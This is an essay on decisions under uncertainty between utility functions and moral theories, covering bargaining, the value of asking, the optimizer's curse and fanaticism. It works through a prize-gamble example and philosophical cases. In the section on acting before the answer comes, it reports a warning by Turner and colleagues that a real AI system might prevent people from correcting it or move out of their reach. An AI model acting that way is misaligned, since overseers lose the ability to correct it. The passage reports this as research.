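Two people can often agree on a deal without knowing how one person's gain compares with the other's. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply this idea to someone torn between moral theories by imagining that the theories negotiate. The adviser could do the same with his two utility functions.

The method needs a disagreement point, which is what happens if the parties fail to agree. Let d₁ and d₂ be its expected utilities under the two functions, and c₁ and c₂ the credences in them. Among the options that are at least as good as the disagreement point under both functions, the adviser picks the one that maximises

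(EU₁(A) − d₁)^c₁ × (EU₂(A) − d₂)^c₂

Multiplying the first function by k multiplies this product by k^c₁ for every option, so the options keep their order. Adding a constant to a function shifts the values of the option and the disagreement point equally, so the constant cancels from the gain. Taking logarithms shows that the method maximises the average logarithm of the gains, so a change of unit only adds the same constant to every option's average.

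The mathematician John Nash derived the version with equal weights in 1950. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, list his four axioms:

- Rescaling a party's utility function doesn't change the outcome.
- No available alternative is better for one party and at least as good for the other.
- Parties in identical positions do equally well.
- Removing an option that the parties wouldn't have chosen makes no difference.

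For a given total, the product is larger when the gains are more even. If each party gains 4, the product is 16, but if one gains 2 and the other 6, it is 12.

Bargaining removes the need for a common unit, but the answer now depends on the disagreement point. Suppose the adviser may let chance decide between the 4 units and the gamble. At even credence, the method gives these results on every scale:

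| What happens without agreement | Best probability of gambling | Advice if she can't randomise |
|---|---|---|
| Each function gets its worse option | 50% | tie |
| She gets nothing | 77% | gamble |
| She gets 1 unit | 39% | keep the 4 |
| She gets 4 units | 0% | keep the 4 |

When people bargain, the disagreement point is what will happen if the talks fail, and it is usually a matter of fact. Moral theories don't really negotiate, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think we have to choose a disagreement point that leads to sensible advice. They suggest the worst available result for each theory, a fixed outcome such as doing nothing, or a lottery that picks which theory to follow, with each theory's chance equal to the credence in it. With only two options, the first and last suggestions both lead to choosing each option with a probability equal to the credence in the theory that favours it.

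Kaczmarek and colleagues set the disagreement point by giving each theory a share of the person's resources in proportion to her credence in it. Suppose Jane has equal credence in two theories, and the best use of her money is fertility treatment under one and contraception under the other. Without a bargain, half her money would go to each cause, and the two donations would cancel out. Malaria nets are valuable under both theories, though less so than the top cause under each, so a bargain puts all the money into nets. Jane can reach this sensible result without comparing the theories' units.

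When a choice can't be divided, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each theory lottery tickets instead of money. Someone with 10% credence that she should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others would have a 10% chance of pushing him. They disagree among themselves about whether this is plausible. Their alternative is to do whatever the lottery would most probably select. In the prize example, that means following the more probable function regardless of the stakes.

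A lottery is a reasonable settlement between two people who want different things, but the client is one person. On any scale, the expected value of a coin toss between her two options is halfway between their values, so at least one option is as good as the toss. Bargaining over each choice separately also fails Gustafsson's test, in which someone's credence in one of two theories is about to rise to 0.6. If that person then uses a weighted lottery, their plan is worth 3.64 under each theory, although always going down is worth 4.

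Bargaining over whole plans avoids this, but the adviser then has to decide how much a plan includes. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to homeless people or to reducing the risk of extinction. She has equal credence in two theories:

| | Value under theory 1 | Value under theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
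| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If she bargains over the two choices separately, she tosses a coin for each, which is worth 0 on average under both theories. If she bargains over them together, she lets two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, which is worth 9 under both.

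Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that Jenny's options are all the plans she can decide on now, and she can easily decide on both matters at once. This gives the right answer for Jenny, but it makes the right choice depend on how far ahead a person can plan. In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one way of maximising expected value. Kaczmarek and colleagues report that by the published version of 2024, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt thought neither approach clearly better.

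### Asking before acting

The adviser may be able to find out more before he has to choose. Suppose he could learn which function is his client's, at no cost and without affecting anything else. She would then take whichever option was better under it:

| | Square root | Levelling-off | Average, data scale | Average, prize scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for sure | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.556 |
| Gamble | 5 | 1.10 | 3.05 | 0.5 |
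| Ask, then choose | 5 | 2 | 3.50 | 0.706 |

(The two middle columns use the data scale.) Asking is at least as good as either option under both functions, and better than each option under one function. Asking is therefore the choice under unanimity, whatever the scale and the credences.

This requires an answer that is certain to be right. If the answer is right only 90% of the time under either function, following it is worth 4.70 under the square root, where gambling is worth 5, and 1.91 under the levelling-off function, where keeping the 4 units is worth 2. Asking is then no longer the best option under both functions. It is still useful, because an adviser who starts with 50% credence in the square root will end up with either 90% or 10%. At 90% he should recommend the gamble on both the data scale and the prize scale, and at 10% he should recommend the 4 units on both. The two scales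 would agree after any answer that is right more than about 77% of the time.

If asking has a price, the choice also depends on the scale again. Suppose a perfectly reliable answer costs 2.5 units, deducted from her winnings. On the data scale, asking averages 3.13 and gambling straight away averages 3.05, so she should pay. On the prize scale, asking averages 0.546 and keeping the 4 units averages 0.556, so she should not.

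With a single utility function, the price causes no such difficulty. Wilson and Marinescu give the example of someone deciding whether to drill for oil. Drilling loses 70 if the site is dry (a 50% chance), gains 50 if there is some oil (30%) and gains 200 if there is a lot (20%), so drilling without a test is worth 20 on average. With the results of a seismic test, she can avoid drilling at the worst sites and expect 52.75. The test costs 10, which leaves 42.75. This is more than 20, so she should buy the test. She can subtract the cost because it is in the same unit as the gains from drilling.

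### Acting before the answer comes

Sometimes an agent has to act while it waits for an answer. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, model an AI assistant that starts with a probability distribution over reward functions. At some unknown time t, a person tells it the true function, and from then on it does whatever is best under that function. It learns nothing about the function before t. Turner and colleagues show that the assistant should choose its earlier actions to maximise the expected value of

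[total discounted mean reward before t] + γ^t × [average, over the possible reward functions, of the best total obtainable from the state it has reached]

The first part is the mean reward that Ramachandran and Amir used. The second measures how well placed the assistant is to serve whichever function turns out to be true. A taxi driver with no passenger similarly waits where he can quickly reach many likely customers. If the assistant expects to learn the true function only in the very distant future, the second part approaches zero, and the assistant can't do better than maximise the mean reward.

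Turner and colleagues tested the idea in two small simulated worlds. An agent could reach its goal by pushing a crate into a corner, where the crate would stay for good, in one world, and by bumping into a person in the other. They compared an agent rewarded only for reaching the goal with one also penalized for changing its ability to pursue 20 randomly chosen other goals. They assumed that after ten steps each agent learned the true reward and acted perfectly from then on.

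They first drew 1,000 true reward functions at random. The agent with the penalty scored higher in 78% of cases in the crate world but in only 49% in the other world, a difference they could not explain. They then used a function that rewarded reaching the goal and punished the side effect, and the agent with the penalty scored 472 and 495 points higher in the two worlds. When they reversed the sign of this function, the agent scored only 2 and 20 points lower. It had given up little by keeping its options open, although the penalty's designers had built the penalty to pass tests like these.

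Both parts of the formula average over reward functions, so the assistant needs a common scale. In the prize example, suppose the offer stays open, the client has a 5% chance each month of learning which reward function is hers, and each month of delay reduces the utility of whatever she ends up with by 1%. Waiting is worth about 83% as much as having the answer today. On the data scale, waiting is worth 2.91 and gambling now is worth 3.05, so she should gamble. On the prize scale, waiting is worth 0.588 and taking the 4 units now is worth 0.556, so she should wait.

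The model also assumes that the answer will come and that the assistant cannot affect when it does. Turner and colleagues warn that a real system might prevent people from correcting it so that it could keep pursuing its current objective, or might move somewhere they could no longer easily reach it. They add that the starting distribution over reward functions is hard to specify.

Even an assistant that accepts every correction may run out of things to learn. *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, an essay on inferring human values from behaviour, considers an AI that has used all possible information about the utility function. If several functions still fit, the AI will average them and maximise the result, so it is once again pursuing a single function that may be wrong. The adviser is in the same position if his client can't answer his question and never faces a choice involving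 larger sums.

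## Does a higher expected value justify acting with confidence?

Suppose the adviser in the prize example has settled on the data scale and can learn nothing more about his client. At even credence, he recommends the gamble. If he says he is confident, he could mean that gambling is the best choice given his credences, or that it is probably the better option under her actual utility function. An expected-value calculation can support the first claim even when the second is false.

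### Best given the credences, or probably best?

If the adviser's credence in the square root is only 30%, the gamble still has the higher average, 2.27 to 2. He should recommend it while thinking it 70% likely that keeping the 4 units is better for her. The gamble's average is higher because its possible gain on this scale is much larger than its possible loss.

An option can even be the best choice when it is certain not to be the best under the true function. Suppose the client is also offered a 90% chance of 30 units:

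| | Square root | Levelling-off | Average, data scale | Average, prize scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for sure | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.556 |
| 50% chance of 100 | 5 | 1.10 | 3.05 | 0.500 |
| 90% chance of 30 | 4.93 | 1.97 | 3.45 | 0.696 |

The two middle columns use the data scale, and the averages are calculated with a credence of one half in each function. The new option comes second under both functions, so the adviser knows that another option would be better for her, but he doesn't know which one. The new option is nearly as good as the best one under each function, and he should recommend it on either scale.

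MacAskill and colleagues describe a moral choice with the same structure. Susan has to decide how to use a medicine, and she is 50% confident that chimpanzees' welfare matters. One option is permissible if their welfare doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does, another is the reverse, and a third is slightly wrong either way. MacAskill and colleagues think Susan should choose the third option, although she is certain that it is wrong.

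Someone who dislikes this conclusion could instead follow whichever theory she finds most credible, but the answer would then depend on how she counts theories. In another of their examples, Tracy has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 98% in prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. She is unsure how much extra weight to give, so she divides the 98% equally among 98 versions, at 1% each. Utilitarianism is now her most credible single theory, and she would follow it even when it conflicts with all 98 versions.

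She could avoid this by choosing the option most likely to be right, regardless of how many theories support it. But that rule doesn't account for how much is at stake. If she has 51% credence in a theory on which one option is slightly wrong, and 49% in a theory on which the alternative is gravely wrong, choosing the alternative seems reckless. That judgment, too, requires comparing "slightly" under one theory with "gravely" under the other.

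### Why act on the calculation at all?

The client will end up with either the 4 units or the gamble, whatever her adviser does. If he refuses to weigh the two functions, she will probably keep what she has. He would have recommended the same thing if his credence in the square root had been below 23%, but then he would have had to defend that credence.

A credence in a utility function can guide a decision even though the client either has that function or doesn't, and chance plays no part as it does in a coin toss. MacAskill and colleagues defend a similar use of credences in moral theories with an example from mathematics. Whether the thousandth digit of π is 7 is not a matter of chance either. But someone who hasn't worked it out should give it a credence of 10%, and should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that wins a dollar if it is 7, because that credence is her best judgement and she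 has nothing better to act on.

MacAskill and colleagues also describe Sophie, who is certain that she shouldn't eat a chicken if it is a person in the morally relevant sense, but unsure whether it is one. She doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what makes something a person. They find it implausible that she must work out which it is before she can decide whether to eat the chicken, and conclude that we should treat moral and factual uncertainty alike.

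This is persuasive for Sophie because the harm of eating a person is the same whichever doubt she has. But in the case of the two elephants and the human, it mattered a great deal whether we were unsure about brains or about values. MacAskill and colleagues apply their argument only where the theories' values are comparable. So once the adviser has a defensible scale, he shouldn't ignore the calculation merely because his uncertainty is about preferences.

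### Where the credences come from

The adviser gave each function a credence of one half because he had thought of two. If he had listed the square root and four slightly different functions that level off, equal credences would have given the square root 20%, and on the data scale he would have recommended the 4 units. With three functions that level off instead of four, the square root would have had 25%, and he would have recommended the gamble.

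Considering every possible value of u(100) at once doesn't remove the problem because, as with the sums in the envelopes, there is more than one way to express having no idea. The adviser could treat equal ranges of u(100), from 2 to 34 on the data scale, as equally likely. Or he could do the same with the matching chance, meaning the chance of 100 units that she would find exactly as good as 4 for sure. This is 2/u(100) and lies between about 6% and 100%:

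| What he treats as equally likely | Chance that the gamble is better for her | Gamble on the data scale (4 for sure is 2) | 4 for sure on the prize scale (gamble is 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ranges of u(100) | 94% | 9.0 | 0.18 |
| Equal ranges of the matching chance | 47% | 3.0 | 0.53 |

On the data scale, he should recommend the gamble under either description. But under the first he is almost sure that it is better for her, while under the second he thinks it is slightly more likely to be worse than better. On the prize scale, his recommendation also depends on the description.

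The adviser can reply that he shouldn't start from ignorance. If he has advised many people who made the same small choices, and has seen what they did when offered 100 units, he can base his credences on that. This is a good answer when such records exist and the client resembles the people in them. It weakens as the prize grows, because fewer people have faced the choice.

He could also favour simpler functions. The square root is easier to write down than 2.1915 × (1 − 0.5437^x), but each belongs to a family of curves, and he had to fit one number to her choices to pick it out, so simplicity hardly separates them. Simplicity also cannot settle how much one unit of a function is worth in units of another. Baker (2024) notes in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* that versions of a moral theory that differ only in how much everything matters are about equally simple, which leaves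 us little except raw intuition to tell them apart.

### When the furthest extrapolation decides

The further a prize lies beyond 4 units, the further apart the two functions are, and the more an average can depend on the larger one. Suppose she could win 1,000,000 units instead of 100. The gamble is then worth 500 under the square root and still 1.10 under the levelling-off function. On the data scale, a credence of just 0.18% in the square root is enough to favour it:

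| Prize | Credence in the square root needed to gamble, data scale | The same, with the functions equal at the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 58% |
| 10,000 | 1.8% | 46% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.18% | 45% |

The adviser has no better evidence about a million units than about 100. If anything, he should trust the square root less at a million, since a function that follows it up to 1,000 units and then levels off would fit her choices equally well. But his doubts would have to grow very fast to change the result, because the credence he needs on the data scale is roughly 1.8 divided by the square root of the prize. It falls by a factor of ten each time the prize grows a hundredfold.

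The last column shows that this depends on the scale. If the prize has the same value under both functions, the square root can't dominate because of an enormous value for the prize. An adviser who uses the data scale therefore needs a good reason, especially when the prize is large.

Economists have met a similar problem with unlikely disasters. An expected utility can be infinite if utilities grow faster than probabilities shrink, as we saw with money under Broome's prior. Geweke (2001), in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility*, examined utility functions with constant relative risk aversion, a widely used family in which someone's attitude to gambling a given share of her consumption doesn't depend on how rich she is. He showed that with these functions, small changes in the assumed probabilities or in prior information can determine whether expected utility exists.

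Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, drew an alarming conclusion from the same kind of function. Let C be consumption about two centuries from now, as a multiple of today's, and let Y be its logarithm. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to poorer people, in proportion to C^(−η) for some positive η. So the value today of one extra unit for certain in the future is

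a discount factor × the expected value of e^(−ηY)

If Y follows a bell curve with a known spread, the expected value of e^(−ηY) is finite. But we have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. When Weitzman averages over the spreads that remain possible, the bell curve becomes a Student's t-distribution, whose tail probabilities fall only as a power of Y. As Y becomes more negative, e^(−ηY) grows faster than those probabilities shrink, so the expected value is infinite. More observations make the tails thinner, but the expected value remains infinite for any finite number of them.

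A Student distribution with ten degrees of freedom looks much like a standard bell curve near the middle, so the two can be hard to tell apart where there are data. But the chance of an outcome at least ten units below the centre is about one in 1.3 million under the Student distribution and less than one in 10^23 under the bell curve. Weitzman argues that we can't learn enough about such extremes from past experience, so the result depends on the prior. He calls his own rough estimate, a 1% chance of more than 20°C of eventual warming, "wildly uncertain".

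Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agrees that the choice of distribution matters, but finds that Weitzman's conclusion requires conditions that many realistic cases don't meet. Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues (2011), in *Weitzman meets Nordhaus*, attribute the problem to the utility function. They prove that expected utility is finite for every distribution only if utility is bounded, with both a ceiling and a floor. In a simplified climate model, they then replace the usual function with a bounded one that nearly matches it at present levels of consumption. With moderate uncertainty, the best policy under the bounded function cuts emissions by an average of 11.35% in the model's second decade, compared with 11.41% under the usual function. The two policies differ widely only when the economy comes close to catastrophe.

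Their result shows that a calculation can take disasters into account without breaking down. It doesn't show that the bounded function is right about disasters, because both functions fit ordinary conditions. Ikefuji and colleagues prefer the bounded one partly because no society would sacrifice everything to avoid a catastrophe. That judgement is sensible, but it concerns the extreme case itself, and they need it before the calculation can give a credible result for that case.

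### Fanaticism and bounded utility

Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if a tiny probability of an enormous gain can outweigh everything else. Baker gives an example with two moral theories whose values are already on a common scale:

| | Moderate theory (credence 0.99999) | Fanatical theory (credence 0.00001) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Option 2 | 5 | 1,000,000 | 15 |

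Someone who maximises the average must choose option 2, even though she is almost certain that it is worse. She can't avoid this by setting her credence in the fanatical theory to zero because, as MacAskill and colleagues point out, no evidence could then ever change her mind. If some acts are infinitely wrong under one theory and infinitely right under another, the average is undefined.

One possible solution is to bound utility. Baker tries passing each value through a function that stays between −100 and 100. Option 1 then averages 9.97 and option 2 about 5, so she should choose option 1. But the bound also removes differences that should matter. Suppose one option is worth 100,000 under a theory with 49% credence and nothing under a rival theory with 51% credence, while a second option is worth nothing under the first theory and 10,000 under the rival. The first option seems clearly better.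 After bounding, each prize is worth 100, so the second option has the higher expected value, 51 to 49.

Baker also objects that a person who is unsure about morality should be unsure whether to use a bound. If she then averages over the bounded and unbounded decision rules, the unbounded rule can dominate the average, and the fanaticism returns. The prize example shows a simple version of this difficulty. The levelling-off function is bounded, but on the data scale, an adviser who is 99% sure of it should still recommend the gamble when a million units are on offer.

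He could also put a ceiling on the square-root function. If he gives that function 1% credence, the gamble has the higher expected value only if the ceiling is above about 183, on a scale where 1 unit has a utility of 1. He can't determine from the client's choices whether the ceiling should be 100 or 300, so his advice would depend on a number he has no way to estimate. He might still prefer some ceiling to none, since it is hard to believe that anyone's utility rises forever.

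MacAskill and colleagues reply that fanaticism is also a problem for ordinary uncertainty about facts, and that whatever solves it there will probably solve it for moral uncertainty too. Baker doubts this because, while we may know that a stranger who promises us astronomical rewards is lying, we don't know that every moral theory with enormous stakes is false.

MacAskill and colleagues also suggest dividing one's credence between several ways of comparing the theories. Doug is nearly sure of utilitarianism, but gives 1% credence to a theory on which lying is infinitely worse than failing to save lives. If a life has the same value under both theories, that 1% credence is enough to make it wrong for him to tell a lie that would save ten people. If a lie is equally bad under both, saving lives becomes enormously important under utilitarianism, and he should lie. Doug needs only a little credence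 in the second comparison for it to determine what he should do.

This works for Doug, but dividing credence between scales raises the original problem again. Suppose the prize is 100 units, and the adviser has 40% credence in the square root and divides his credence equally between the data scale and the prize scale. If he keeps the square root's unit fixed, one unit of the levelling-off function counts as 1 on the data scale and 4.56 on the prize scale, which averages 2.78, and he should recommend the 4 units. If he keeps the levelling-off function's unit fixed, one unit of the square root counts as 1 on the data scale and 0.22 on the prize scale, which averages 0.61, and he should recommend the gamble.

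### Why the winning estimate is usually too high

Even when the scale is settled, the option with the highest estimated value tends to turn out worse than estimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose three options are equally good, and an analyst makes an unbiased estimate of each one's value, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 1. If she picks the option with the highest estimate, that estimate will overstate the option's value by 0.85 on average, because the highest estimate is usually one with a positive error. With 30 options, the average overstatement would be about 2. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives the example of choosing a checkout lane that turns out to be slower than it looked.

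The problem shrinks as the options become less alike. In a correction that replaced some figures in their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give these results for three options whose true values are evenly spaced:

| Gap between neighbouring options | Average overstatement | Chance of picking the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

When the estimates are equally rough, the curse mostly affects how good the analyst thinks her choice is. The overstatement is greatest when the options are equal, and then it doesn't matter which one she picks. The curse can do more harm when some estimates are much rougher than others. Suppose two options are equally good, but one estimate has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other has a standard deviation of 2. The rougher estimate is higher half the time, and then it overstates the option's value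 by about 1.6 on average. If the analyst trusts it, she might give up a lot to switch to an option that is no better. Estimates extrapolated far beyond the data are usually rough.

The standard remedy is to start from a prior over the true values and move each estimate towards it, moving the rougher ones further. If the prior has mean m and variance v, and the estimate's error has variance e, then

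adjusted value = m + [v / (v + e)] × (estimate − m)

Suppose the adviser calculates that the gamble is worth 3.05, with an error whose standard deviation is 2. Before calculating, he expected gambles like this to be worth about 1.5. If his prior has a standard deviation of 1, the adjusted value is 1.81, and he should recommend the 4 units, which are worth 2. If it has a standard deviation of 2, the adjusted value is 2.28, and he should recommend the gamble.

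The analyst therefore has to defend the prior. A prior that is too wide also leaves part of the bias in place. Suppose the true values of three options and the errors in their estimates both have a standard deviation of 1. If the analyst assumes a standard deviation of 2 for the true values, the adjustment removes only about 40% of the average disappointment.

When there are many similar options, she can estimate the prior from the spread of the estimates. This is part of hierarchical Bayesian analysis. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, notes that the statistician's own 2007 article on the problem and Smith and Winkler's article both used it. A company with thousands of past experiments can do this well, but an adviser with one client and one unusual offer has much less data to work with.

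If an adviser's expected value of 3.05 already reflects all his evidence and a well-founded prior, he doesn't need to adjust it again. The optimizer's curse affects estimates that people take at face value, and a credence of one half chosen for lack of a better idea may well lead to such an estimate.

### Leaving the credences imprecise

The adviser might decide that no exact credence is justified, and say only that his credence in the square root is between 20% and 60%. With the original prize of 100 units, the gamble is better on the data scale at most credences in this range, but not at those below 23%. Maximality, a common rule for such cases, applies unanimity to credences. It permits an option unless another is better at every credence in the range, so here it permits both options.

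Imprecise credences don't automatically stop extreme values from dominating the decision. With a prize of a million units, the gamble is better on the data scale at every credence from 20% to 60%. Maximality would leave the choice open only if the credence range extended below 0.18%.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves has discussed imprecise credences in connection with "cluelessness" about the distant effects of our actions. Helping someone across a road might change who is born centuries later, but so might not helping, and we have no more reason to expect good effects from one than from the other. Greaves thinks we can reasonably ignore such effects. In harder cases, we have particular reasons on both sides and can't say how they balance. Saving lives, for instance, may change the size of the population, which could be good or bad. Andreas Mogensen argued in 2021 that if we respond to such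 cases with imprecise credences and maximality, we may be unable to say that giving to an effective malaria charity is better than giving to one that grants wishes to sick children.

The prize example resembles the harder cases. The adviser has reasons to expect that large sums matter to his client and reasons to expect that they soon stop mattering. A range of credences describes his position more accurately than a single credence of 50%, but it may leave him with no advice to give.

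Indecision can also mean missing a sure gain when choices come in pairs. The philosopher Adam Elga considers two bets on the same event. One loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't, and the other does the reverse. Someone who accepts both is certain to gain $5. But if her credence in the event ranges from 10% to 80%, maximality permits her to refuse each bet when it is offered separately, and so gain nothing. She can avoid this by planning for both bets together, if she knows the second one is coming.

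A view that treats some options as incomparable can also block a decision, even when it has very little credence. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone with 99.99% credence in utilitarianism and 0.01% in a view on which one person's wellbeing can't be compared with another's. She can save a hundred lives or prevent one other person's headache. Suppose she prefers an option only if it has the higher expected value under every possible way of filling in the second view's missing comparisons. One way makes the headache a trillion times as important as the lives, so she can't conclude that saving the lives is better. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this by giving both views the same variance, which limits the stakes of the unlikely view. Someone who rejects variance normalisation would need another way to limit those stakes.

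Imprecise credences give the adviser good reason not to claim that the gamble is probably better for his client. They are a weaker reason to withhold a recommendation, because she still has to choose. If he recommends the gamble, he should tell her that other reasonable credences would support keeping the 4 units.

### Morally underdefined situations

The client's preferences may be incomplete, with no definite preference about 100 units for the adviser to discover. Stuart Armstrong uses the term "morally underdefined" for situations so unlike those that shaped our moral views that we aren't sure how to judge them.

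One of Armstrong's examples is the secession of southern states from the United States before the Civil War. The Constitution seemed to forbid secession, but nobody had settled whether the president could use force to stop it. Abraham Lincoln's predecessor held that the states had no right to leave and that the federal government had no power to prevent it. Lincoln claimed war powers and fought. Armstrong thinks people could have extended the existing precedents in several ways.

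His other examples are about the future. Suppose we could copy human minds into computers, but imperfectly. This might end death and much suffering, but the copies might have altered personalities or lose their memories after a year. People have never had to decide how much such damage would be acceptable. Armstrong argues that a wrong decision could be disastrous when the possible good and harm are both huge, and that an AI should not act on one way of extending our values before we have thought the matter through. He also asks how much extra risk of human extinction we would accept to avoid such outcomes, and thinks it's important to get the answer right.

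A reader objected that the world itself is definite and only our intuitions are unclear, and Armstrong agreed. If the client has no preference yet about large prizes, neither candidate function is the true one, and the adviser's claim that "the gamble is probably better under her true function" has no clear meaning. His credences might instead describe what she would prefer after thinking about it, but that could depend on how he explains the choice and on what she reads or whom she talks to first.

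Armstrong's argument is strongest when waiting does little harm and the decision is hard to reverse, because people can then form a view before they act. It is weaker when delay is dangerous. In Lincoln's case, doing nothing would have let the states leave, so he could not wait until people agreed on an answer.
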